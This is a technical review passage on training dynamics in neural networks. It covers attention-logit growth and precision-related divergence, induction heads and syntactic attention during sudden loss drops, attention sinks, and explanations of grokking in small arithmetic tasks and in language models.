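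Google researchers found that growing attention scores, or logits, made training unstable in a vision model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the problem in much smaller models by raising the learning rate. The logits grew because the queries and keys became larger, while their alignment did not increase. Every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 early in training diverged. Extrapolating from smaller models, the team predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass this level at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model diverged when they trained it.

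They also imposed large attention logits on a network with 10 million parameters. Its loss worsened when the logits reached around 1,000, and by 10,000 it was worse than that of a model with no attention or multi-layer perceptrons. Such large logits would matter even in exact arithmetic, because logit growth changes which information an attention head passes on.

One remedy, query-key normalization, rescales the queries and keys before the head compares them. It allowed a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model (2025) with a different method, QK-Clip, which measures the largest logit in each head and shrinks the query and key weights if that logit exceeds a threshold. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on automated driving, reports that a similar rule with a threshold of 1,000 removed the loss spikes from its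 vision model. In preliminary experiments for the language model *Motif 3* (2026), however, clipping shrank a shared set of key weights faster than training could restore them, and the weights approached zero.

A run can come close to failure without any sign in the loss. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) compares two runs with Muon, an optimizer that evens out its updates across directions. Without a limit on queries and keys, the loss began to rise slowly at step 80,000 and the run crashed at step 104,000. With a limit, the loss stayed between 3.0 and 3.1, even though one attention head's largest score jumped from 209 to 27,264 around step 86,000 before the limit brought it down.

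### Rounding errors inside attention

Most large models compute attention with FlashAttention or a similar program, which works through the text in blocks to save memory. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, investigated a small GPT-2 language model whose loss exploded after several thousand steps in BF16. They traced the failure backwards to a rounding bias:

1. Several positions tie for the highest score, and the program gives each of them a weight of exactly 1 before normalization.
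2. If the numbers it then adds are mostly negative, the sums tend to round in the same direction. In one case −4.704 became −4.719.
3. The program reuses the rounded output when it calculates the gradient of the query weights.
4. The errors point in nearly the same direction at step after step, so they accumulate and the query weights grow until the loss explodes.

Preventing attention weights of exactly 1 restored stability, as did computing the output of six heads in one layer in FP32. Qiu and Yao add that attention sinks, tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content, make such weights more likely. A learned feature can therefore make the network vulnerable to an arithmetic fault.

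Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, reproduced the collapse and found that it depended on keeping running totals in 16 bits. All six runs with 16-bit totals collapsed, and neither of the two runs with 32-bit totals did. Standard versions of FlashAttention keep these totals in 32 bits, and two runs with FlashAttention-2 did not collapse, though they lasted only 4,900 steps. These results cast doubt on whether the fault explains failures in ordinary use.

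More broadly, they found that errors from different places can cause the same failure. When they rounded the gradients of the multi-layer perceptrons or of attention's value weights to four bits, the query weights again grew out of control, and all four runs collapsed. With query-key normalization, none of the four runs collapsed. The direction of the error mattered more than its size. An error injected into attention collapsed all five runs, but when they randomly changed the error's signs and kept its magnitude, none of four runs collapsed.

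Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, found a related fault in FlashAttention-3, which is in general use. The mathematics resembles that of the output layer. For each query, the gradients of the scores sum to zero, so adding the same vector to every key should not affect the query's gradient. Rounding leaves a small remainder $\rho$ in that sum, which produces an error of

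$$\alpha\,\rho\,\mu_k,$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor and $\mu_k$ is the attention-weighted mean of the keys. As the keys grow, so does the error. In an example with four keys that share a first coordinate of 65,536, the correct gradient for that coordinate is 0 and the computed one is −24.

Their model had 450 million parameters and trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Then its gradients grew about a thousandfold, and it finished with a loss of 1.866, compared with 1.665 for a matching run with FP32 attention. To find the cause, they froze the model at 33.6 billion tokens and recomputed the backward pass of two attention layers in FP32. The loss was identical, but the typical size of the gradient fell from 5,354 to 18, which means nearly all of the original gradient was numerical error.

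A partial repair stopped the blow-up, and the loss ended only 0.01 to 0.02 above that of the FP32 run. But the scores in one layer still reached a typical size of about 49,000, compared with 7 in the FP32 run. The matched comparison used a single seed. The team also trained three smaller, more conventional transformers at four times their base learning rate, and these also became unstable. Recomputing the gradient in FP32 at the largest peak of one run gave almost the same value, so rounding in the backward pass did not cause that peak.

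### Aligned weights and 8-bit training

An 8-bit format leaves even less room for large numbers. Fishman and colleagues linked late instability in 8-bit training to SwiGLU, a common type of multi-layer perceptron that multiplies two projections of the same input. During long training, the weight vectors that produce a pair of projections can gradually align. The product of the projections then grows roughly with the square of the input. If both projections double from 10 to 20, their product rises from about 100 to about 400. A few such outliers can exceed the range that the 8-bit format handles well, even after training has looked stable for a long time.

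### What a late divergence indicates about the network

The output layer drifts gradually, and the number format affects when training fails at a given learning rate. A late divergence can therefore occur without a new ability or circuit forming at that moment. However, none of these studies tracked abilities through the failure, so they cannot rule out a coincidental change.

Drift in the output layer doesn't change the network's predictions until rounding interferes, but extreme attention logits change how the network computes. In the failing 450-million-parameter run, 99.4% of the queries in one layer put more than 99.9% of their attention on a single position, while none did in the FP32 run. The network's internal state really did change, but numerical error caused the change and the model became worse.

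Correct arithmetic may not undo such a change. Chen, Dong and colleagues also tried the released version of Qiu and Yao's fix in their model, but it caused a different rounding failure. When they later substituted exact attention at one checkpoint, the loss was 3.61, compared with 3.51 under the faulty arithmetic, because the weights had adapted to the errors.

Intervening earlier can prevent a divergence and also test its cause. Xie and colleagues switched the attention totals to 32-bit precision partway through training a model with 350 million parameters. That run finished with a loss of 4.03, while the branch without the change ended at 8.28. If higher precision prevents a divergence, rounding was necessary for that divergence, whatever else the network was learning at the time.

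## What changes inside a language model when the loss drops suddenly?

The two best-documented internal changes in language models coincide with a sudden drop in the loss, whereas optimizer faults and rounding errors push it up. In one, the model learns to continue patterns from earlier in the text. In the other, some of its attention heads begin to follow grammatical relations. During each change, the loss falls steeply for a short time, while over the rest of training it falls slowly.

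### How an induction head works

An induction head relies on another attention head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mira Tolk met Mira", with each word as one token. The two heads together predict "Tolk":

1. The earlier head, a previous-token head, copies information from each token to the next position. The vector at "Tolk" now also contains a trace of "Mira".
2. At the second "Mira", the induction head searches for positions that carry a trace of "Mira". It attends to "Tolk" and raises that token's logit.

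A standard transformer needs at least two layers to do this, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). In the first layer, the vector at "Tolk" contains nothing about the token before it, so a search for "Mira" cannot find "Tolk".

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in the training data. Olsson and colleagues therefore test for it by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. A head counts as an induction head if, in the copy, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit.

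### The bump in the loss curve

A team at the AI company Anthropic tracked 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. Their in-context-learning score measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. Early in training, the score was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that level, the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

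Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came 1–2% of the way through training. The loss curve also had what Olsson and colleagues call a bump, a stretch where the loss falls more steeply than before and after. It was the only part of training in which the descent sped up instead of slowing down. One-layer models formed no induction heads, gained little from context and had no bump.

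Losses on individual tokens are stronger evidence than timing alone that the bump is connected to copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, predictions improved sharply for the end of "Dursleys", a name that appears several times. They became worse for the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs" and a mechanism that copies earlier patterns would predict it again.

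The co-occurrence is less impressive than it seems from the number of models. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once and, apart from a few experiments with other data, gave all of them the same tokens in the same order. Something in the data at that point in training could have affected every model at once. However, small models trained on a different dataset went through the same change, and no scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay coincided with it. The order of events is unclear in the large models, some of which had only 15 checkpoints.

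### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To test whether induction heads cause the improvement, Olsson and colleagues made them easier to form. They let each head mix the key vector at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j+\bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets the number $\alpha$ for each head and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. At a value of 0.2, the key at "Tolk" would be 80% the key of "Mira". A single head can then find "Tolk" by searching for "Mira", without help from an earlier layer.

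One-layer models with this change did learn to use context, and deeper models learned it sooner than usual. This is good evidence for a causal link, because making the heads easier to form affected whether or when the models improved. Other circuits may also have benefited, since the change makes any circuit that needs information about neighbouring tokens easier to build.

Ablation provides the strongest evidence, but only for small models. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, from the start of the bump until the end of training. In small models that also had multi-layer perceptrons, ablation showed that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues consider the evidence that they account for most of it only suggestive. Attention and perceptron layers can interact, which makes the effect of removing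 one head harder to interpret.

The team ran no ablations on the full-scale models. A complete set would require about 21 times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters. The evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is therefore mainly correlation and analogy with small models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the team found heads that passed the copying test and also handled more abstract patterns. One helped to translate between English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in a puzzle about categories of words.

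Another possible explanation is that the models learn a general ability to combine attention heads across layers at this point. This would make induction heads possible along with many other circuits, and those other circuits might account for much of the improvement in larger models. Olsson and colleagues consider this the most compelling alternative. They also warn that the mechanism behind in-context learning could change later even if the in-context-learning score stays at 0.4 nats.

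### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, tested how the timing depends on training settings. They found that the heads form after approximately

$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

training steps, where $B$ is the number of text sequences in each batch and $C$ is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 such sequences it gives about 780 steps, or 410 million tokens. Larger batches therefore bring the heads in fewer steps but after more text. The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the Anthropic models is not a general constant.

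The formula's predictions of when the heads form, measured in training tokens, had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values in models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Adding model size to the formula did not significantly improve the predictions. Aoyama and colleagues also trained with three random seeds for each of six combinations of batch size and sequence length. The timing varied little between seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain when the heads form. The formula does not predict the bump in the loss.

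In these experiments, head-level scores rose shortly before the model became accurate at completing repeated pairs of tokens. Part of this delay arises because a prediction counts as accurate only if the correct token ranks first. The average rank of the correct token improved at about the same time as the heads formed.

Induction heads did not form when training sequences had 16 tokens or fewer. Raising the share of sequences with naturally repeated token pairs made the heads stronger but did not significantly change when they appeared. Aoyama and colleagues conclude that repetition in the data determines how strong the heads become, while the amount of text per training step determines when they form.

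### Syntactic attention in masked language models

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a masked language model. During training, 15% of the tokens are hidden, and the model learns to predict them from the text on both sides. The researchers trained the 12-layer version with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps, because training became numerically unstable in at least one seed after that.

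In the sentence "She reads long letters", "long" depends on "letters", which in turn depends on "reads". Some of BERT's heads specialize in one kind of relation, such as that between an adjective and its noun, and direct most of a word's attention to its grammatical partner. The paper's name for this is syntactic attention structure. For each word $i$ and head $h$, a simple probe picks the word with the strongest attention link in either direction:

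$$f_h(i)=\arg\max_j\;\max\bigl(\alpha^h_{ij},\,\alpha^h_{ji}\bigr),$$

where $\alpha^h_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$. The team chose the most accurate head for each grammatical relation. The syntactic attention score, known as the unlabeled attachment score, is the share of words for which the chosen head identifies the correct parent, the word on which they depend.

The team measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair contrasts "These patients do respect themselves" with the same sentence ending in "himself". The model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version, so guessing scores 50%.

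To date each change, the team looked for the step $t$ at which a curve $f$ bends upward most sharply:

$$\arg\max_t\;\bigl[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\bigr]-\bigl[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\bigr].$$

The events followed the same order in all three seeds, around 20,000 to 30,000 steps into training. The syntactic attention score jumped as the loss began to fall steeply, then levelled off while the loss continued to drop. Grammatical accuracy began to rise during this second part of the fall, before the loss levelled off.

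A sudden drop could also occur because the optimizer briefly takes longer steps, so that ordinary progress happens in fewer of them. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tested this by plotting the same curves against the distance the weights had moved. The changes were still abrupt, as they were when the team replaced accuracy with graded measures, so the abruptness was not due to a pass-or-fail threshold.

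### Suppressing and promoting the structure

The order of events fits the idea that syntactic attention makes the grammatical ability possible, but a third factor could produce both. The team therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j).$$

The sum runs over grammatically connected pairs of words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ measures the strongest attention between them. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes this attention and a negative $\lambda$ rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the team tested the models after further training. The loss column includes only the word-prediction loss.

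| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When syntactic attention was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention score nor grammatical accuracy had a clear turning point. This suggests that syntactic attention is necessary for the sudden gain in grammatical accuracy, and it is stronger evidence than ablating a finished model would give. BLiMP accuracy still reached 0.67, well above chance, so the model can acquire part of the ability in other ways.

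The timing experiments strengthen the case that syntactic attention causes the gain in grammatical accuracy. When Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues briefly penalized syntactic attention, its jump came sooner and was larger once the penalty ended. Grammatical accuracy always began to rise after the attention score did, even when they changed the timing of the jump. The penalty may also have affected related features, so they allow that the cause could be a closely associated structure instead.

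Rewarding syntactic attention improved the loss early in training but led to the highest loss in the table. Across 25 finished BERT models that differed only in their seeds, the attention score had no significant correlation with either the loss or BLiMP accuracy. The scores ranged only from about 0.38 to 0.46, so this is little evidence of what would happen if the attention structure were missing.

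The suppressed models also had a sudden drop in loss at around step 6,000, before the usual one. Syntactic attention could not have caused it. The team attributes it to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention, and suggests that this strategy treats the text more like an unordered collection of words. A sudden drop can therefore indicate that something in the model has changed without identifying which circuit changed.

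This early drop was also a sensitive period. Models did worst on every measure when the suppression ended during the drop, rather than before or after it. When the suppression ended later, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur.

### Attention sinks form at a different time

Attention sinks also develop during training, and people sometimes group them with induction heads as part of one "emergence of attention". *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the two in public checkpoints of three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE has about seven billion but uses only about one billion for each token. Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on DCLM, a large collection of filtered web text, and Pythia on the Pile, an older collection.

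Xu counted a head as an induction head if the correct position received at least 50 times as much attention as other positions on average. For a sink head, the first token had to receive at least 30 times as much. The table shows the first sampled checkpoint, in billions of training tokens, at which each model reached each of two milestones.

| Model | Three induction heads | Half of all heads are sinks |
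|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 |
| OLMoE | 20 | 419 |

In the two DCLM models, the milestones are separated by factors of about 11 and 21. The pace at which sinks developed also differed between models. In OLMo, sink heads rose from 7% of all heads at 117 billion tokens to 70% at the next sampled checkpoint, 264 billion. The increase was gradual in Pythia and in OLMoE, where sink heads went from 3.5% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 76% at the end.

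The exact ratios depend on the milestones chosen, because three heads mark the start of one process while half of all heads is far into the other. The separation is clearest in OLMo, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still had no sinks at 52 billion. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already contained both kinds of head, so it is unknown which appeared first.

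OLMo's induction heads may also have begun to form earlier than the table suggests. Xu found one of the model's three final induction heads at the first checkpoint, after 2 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues expected the transition in OLMo models to come before 4 billion tokens. An earlier date would widen the gap between the two changes, so they would still be separate events in OLMo.

Xu had only one run of each model, so the contrast between OLMo's jump and OLMoE's gradual rise could come from something other than their architectures. The study compares attention patterns but not loss curves, so it can't show whether the sinks affected the loss.

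The models kept the ability to copy repeated patterns, but the heads responsible for it changed. Only about a third of the heads in either the first or the final set of induction heads in a model were in both sets.

Removing three of Pythia's early induction heads at the checkpoint where they first appeared cut accuracy on a copying test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, those heads had become attention sinks, and removing them made no meaningful difference. In OLMoE, one strong early head instead began attending to previous copies of the current token. It no longer counted as an induction head, but removing it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points.

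### Why copying can appear abruptly

Lavie and colleagues, whose work on first- and second-order transitions appeared earlier, offer a theory of the first half of an induction circuit. Their one-layer network learns to output the previous token at every position, which is the job of a previous-token head. They describe its attention as a mixture of two patterns:

$$G=c_1\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L}+c_G\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}.$$

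Here $L$ is the number of positions, $\mathbf{1}$ is a matrix of ones that spreads attention evenly, and $G^*$ attends only to the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, the weights at each position must sum to one, so $c_1=1-c_G/\sqrt{L}$. For a sequence of 25 tokens, $c_G=0$ gives every position a weight of 0.04, while $c_G=5$ gives the previous token all the attention.

Only one number can then change, and the theory has two competing solutions for it, one with nearly even attention and one with copying. More training data makes copying more favourable. At a critical amount of data, the preferred solution switches from nearly even attention to copying, which produces the first-order transition.

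Linear attention doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so the network can start by ignoring the context. With more data, it learns to spread its attention evenly. This change is a second-order transition, and a gradual shift towards copying follows it. The loss falls quickly, reaches a plateau and falls again more slowly. Softmax attention is even by default, so it skips the first of these stages.

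Networks trained with Adam matched the predictions closely. But the theory varies the amount of training data, and each point on its curves is a separate trained network, so it does not establish how abruptly copying would appear during a single training run. It also covers a one-layer network trained with explicit labels, whereas language models form both halves of the circuit while learning to predict text.

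Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied both halves during training. Their two-layer transformers predicted sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities, and they varied the number of chains in the training data.

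With many chains, the loss first settled at the level expected from using only how often each state had appeared in the sequence. It then dropped abruptly to the level expected from using which states had followed the current one. During the drop, the two layers formed an induction circuit. The first layer began to attend to the previous state, and the second began to attend to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one.

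When trained on few chains, the same architecture memorized them and gradually learned to identify them from pairs of neighbouring states, without forming an induction head. The diversity of the data therefore affected both which mechanism the model learned and how abruptly the change happened. Some internal transitions do not appear in the total loss.

With an intermediate number of chains, the loss dropped suddenly when the induction circuit formed, but the circuit did not last. Gibson and colleagues found that the network later memorized the chains, and the induction pattern faded while the training loss kept falling. The sudden drop marked a real reorganization, but a different circuit produced the lower loss that followed, and the network could no longer predict sequences from new chains.

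## What is rebuilt inside a network during grokking?

The circuits in the previous section formed while the training loss was falling steeply, but in grokking, a network changes how it computes its answers after the loss has levelled off. Small arithmetic tasks are the best place to study this, because researchers can work out almost everything the finished network does.

### The original finding

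*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported the effect, in two-layer transformers with about 400,000 parameters. The networks learned tables of equations of the form $a\circ b=c$, where $\circ$ was an operation such as addition or division modulo 97. Every number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. Each network trained on some of the equations in a table and had to fill in the rest.

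In the best-known run, the network learned division modulo 97 from half of the division table. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. The loss on these unseen equations rose between about steps 100 and 100,000.

The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations of five objects, when networks trained on about 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, so going from 30% to 25% would make the wait five to eight times as long. With larger shares of the table, accuracy on seen and unseen equations tended to rise together. The networks failed on a few operations, such as $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, even with 95% of the table.

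Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the networks needed, compared with most other changes to training. However, the best-known run used no weight decay, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, where adding $b$ turns the hand forward $b$ places and 0 follows 112. The network places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation.

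Each circle has a frequency $k$, and one unit corresponds to $k/113$ of a full turn. With $w_k=2\pi k/113$, the computation has three steps:

1. The embedding represents $a$ by $\cos(w_ka)$ and $\sin(w_ka)$, and $b$ in the same way.
2. The attention heads and the multi-layer perceptron multiply these values to obtain the position of the sum:

$$\cos(w_k(a+b))=\cos(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)-\sin(w_ka)\sin(w_kb),$$

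$$\sin(w_k(a+b))=\sin(w_ka)\cos(w_kb)+\cos(w_ka)\sin(w_kb).$$

3. The output layer compares this position with that of every possible answer $c$. With $s=a+b$, it gives $c$ a score of

$$\cos(w_k(s-c))=\cos(w_ks)\cos(w_kc)+\sin(w_ks)\sin(w_kc)$$

and adds up the scores from all the frequencies. For the right answer, $s-c$ is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1.

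The sum of 70 and 60 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17. At $k=14$, the number 70 lies at 242.1° and 60 lies at 156.1°. These angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same position as 38.2°, where 17 lies. But 25 lies at 35.0°, so it would score almost as well with this frequency alone. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table gives the scores when all five are weighted equally.

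| Candidate answer | Score with $k=14$ only | Total for five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

The evidence for this circuit is unusually complete. Sums of these cosines explain 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues erased only the ten directions in the perceptron's output that carry the sines and cosines, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

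Other networks can learn different circuits for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier work in which changing the training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

The right measurement also depends on the task. Networks that learn multiplication modulo a prime seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the waves used to measure the frequencies. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5. When the researchers ordered the numbers by exponent, they found that the network uses a few frequencies and adds the exponents on a circle.

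### Three stages of training

Nanda and colleagues tracked the circuit through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its loss when they are removed, calculated only on the training examples. Memorized answers should spread over many frequencies, so removing a few hardly affects them. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorization and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

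The two measures divide the main run into three stages. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall | Flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

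The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs while test accuracy stayed poor. The memorized component was still producing wrong answers for unseen pairs, which *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise that hampers the general algorithm. In the cleanup stage, weight decay removed the memorized component and test accuracy jumped. The jump therefore shows when the memorized component stopped interfering, long after the circuit began to form.

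The training loss fell during the first 1,400 epochs and then stayed flat, so someone watching only that measure could reasonably have stopped the run there. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which showed that the network was still changing but not what was forming. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict from their measures when the jump would come.

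### Circuit efficiency

The network already answers every training example correctly, so it is not obvious why training should replace one circuit with another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their answer on the full quantity that training minimizes when it includes weight decay:

$$L=L_{\text{cross-entropy}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

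The second term grows with the squares of the weights $\theta$, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Cross-entropy keeps falling as correct answers get larger logits, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay pushes weights toward zero. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Suppose two circuits produce the same logits, but the squared weights add up to 200 in one and 100 in the other. Training can then lower $L$ by shifting weight from the first circuit to the second, even if every answer is already right.

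On this account, grokking needs a general circuit that is more efficient than memorization but slower to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation that learned only the strengths of two ready-made lookup tables, one general and one memorizing. When they made the general table less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, test loss fell together with training loss.

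Efficiency should also depend on the size of the training set. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, while a general circuit handles it without changing. Memorization should therefore be more efficient for very small datasets, and the general circuit should overtake it at some critical size. To test this, the team trained networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the circular algorithm. With more data, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logits. The general ones did not, although efficiency varied a lot between seeds.

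The theory also predicted a previously unreported effect, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all the pairs until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on only a small subset. Below a critical subset size, test accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. As predicted, the critical size was the same at different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new material, because the team only removed examples.

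Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of both, which is called semi-grokking. The theory allows this outcome but does not require it. Of 200 runs that trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible pairs, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully.

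A network can also return to memorization while its data stay the same, as Gibson and colleagues showed in experiments with Markov chains. They explain this by how fast each circuit forms and how much the network can store, rather than by how efficiently the circuits use weights. The circuit that forms faster appears first, but the general one seems to last only if the network can't store all the chains. Above a certain number of chains, the network kept the general circuit indefinitely.

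### From fixed to learned features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer an explanation that does not need weight decay. In lazy training, the weights $w$ move so little from their starting values $w_0$ that the network's output for an input $x$ is approximately

$$f(w,x)\approx f(w_0,x)+\nabla_wf(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

In lazy training, the gradient $\nabla_wf(w_0,x)$ acts as a fixed set of features determined by the random initial weights, and the network can only learn how to combine them. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that a network groks when it first fits the training data with its initial features and later learns better ones.

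The main example is a network that learns the square of one weighted sum of its inputs. With $D$ inputs, a lazy network needs on the order of $D^2$ examples to generalize, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. For 100 inputs, these are roughly 10,000 and 100 examples. With a training set between these sizes, a lazy network can fit the training data but does badly on new data until its features change. In the experiment, the network first fitted a partly linear function, which made the test loss rise. The loss fell later, when the network's weights lined up with those in the weighted sum.

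Multiplying the network's output by a number $\alpha$ controlled the delay. When $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the training data, so the features barely move at first. A small $\alpha$ forces the features to change early. Lowering $\alpha$ eliminated grokking in the one-layer transformer of Nanda and colleagues and in a network that classified handwritten digits.

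### Where the two explanations differ

The clearest disagreement is about the size of the weights. If a more efficient circuit takes over, the weights should shrink, as they did in the main run of Nanda and colleagues. But when Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network to add modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay, it grokked while its weights grew. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, because others had already observed grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour general circuits, with weight decay adding to the effect.

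In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had already made networks grok on tasks with images, language and molecules. One way to do this is to start with very large weights. Varma and colleagues attribute the resulting delay in the general circuit to the time weight decay needs to shrink those weights, while Kumar and colleagues think large initial weights matter because they make training lazy. The digit experiment supports Kumar and colleagues' explanation, since changing $\alpha$ removed the delay without changing the initial weights.

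Ungrokking is better evidence for the efficiency explanation. If grokking were only the late discovery of good features, it would be unclear why a network loses them when some examples are removed from its training data. The explanations may also be compatible. Varma and colleagues do not explain why general circuits form slowly, and delayed feature learning could be the reason. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may help push a network out of lazy training.

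A late jump in accuracy is not enough to identify what changed inside a network. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model in which similar learning curves have different causes. Even when that model has almost learned the useful feature, leftover contributions from irrelevant inputs can delay good test accuracy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal role of weight size as still unclear.

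### Delayed generalization in language models

Grokking is harder to define for language models because they see most of their training text only once, and developers judge them on tasks other than predicting the next token. Recent studies have therefore had to adapt the definition.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, the seven-billion-parameter model from the previous section. They counted a training text as memorized once its loss had become low and stayed close to its final value. They matched groups of these texts with similar benchmark questions on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. In the mathematics groups they plotted, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the matching texts had levelled off. This delay was longer for texts that took longer to memorize.

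OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Li and colleagues measured which experts each text used and found that different texts began to follow more similar routes after memorization. Across the four subjects, the average difference between routes had a correlation of −0.93 to −0.98 with benchmark accuracy. Training loss had a correlation of −0.07 to 0.79 with accuracy, so it predicted these gains poorly.

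These correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all from the period when accuracy was already rising. Any quantity that changed steadily over that period would correlate strongly with accuracy. The steep rises are also partly a product of the method, because each group contains questions that became reliably correct at the same checkpoint. A text could count as memorized before the model had trained on it, which is not memorization in the original sense. Routes through experts are measured inside the network, but Li and colleagues did not identify a circuit that produces the better answers.

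Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, point out that Li and colleagues briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, so the gains may not come from pre-training alone. Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by testing grammar directly with BLiMP. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps, on about 200 million tokens. They split BLiMP's sentence pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "this sketch", had appeared word for word in the training text.

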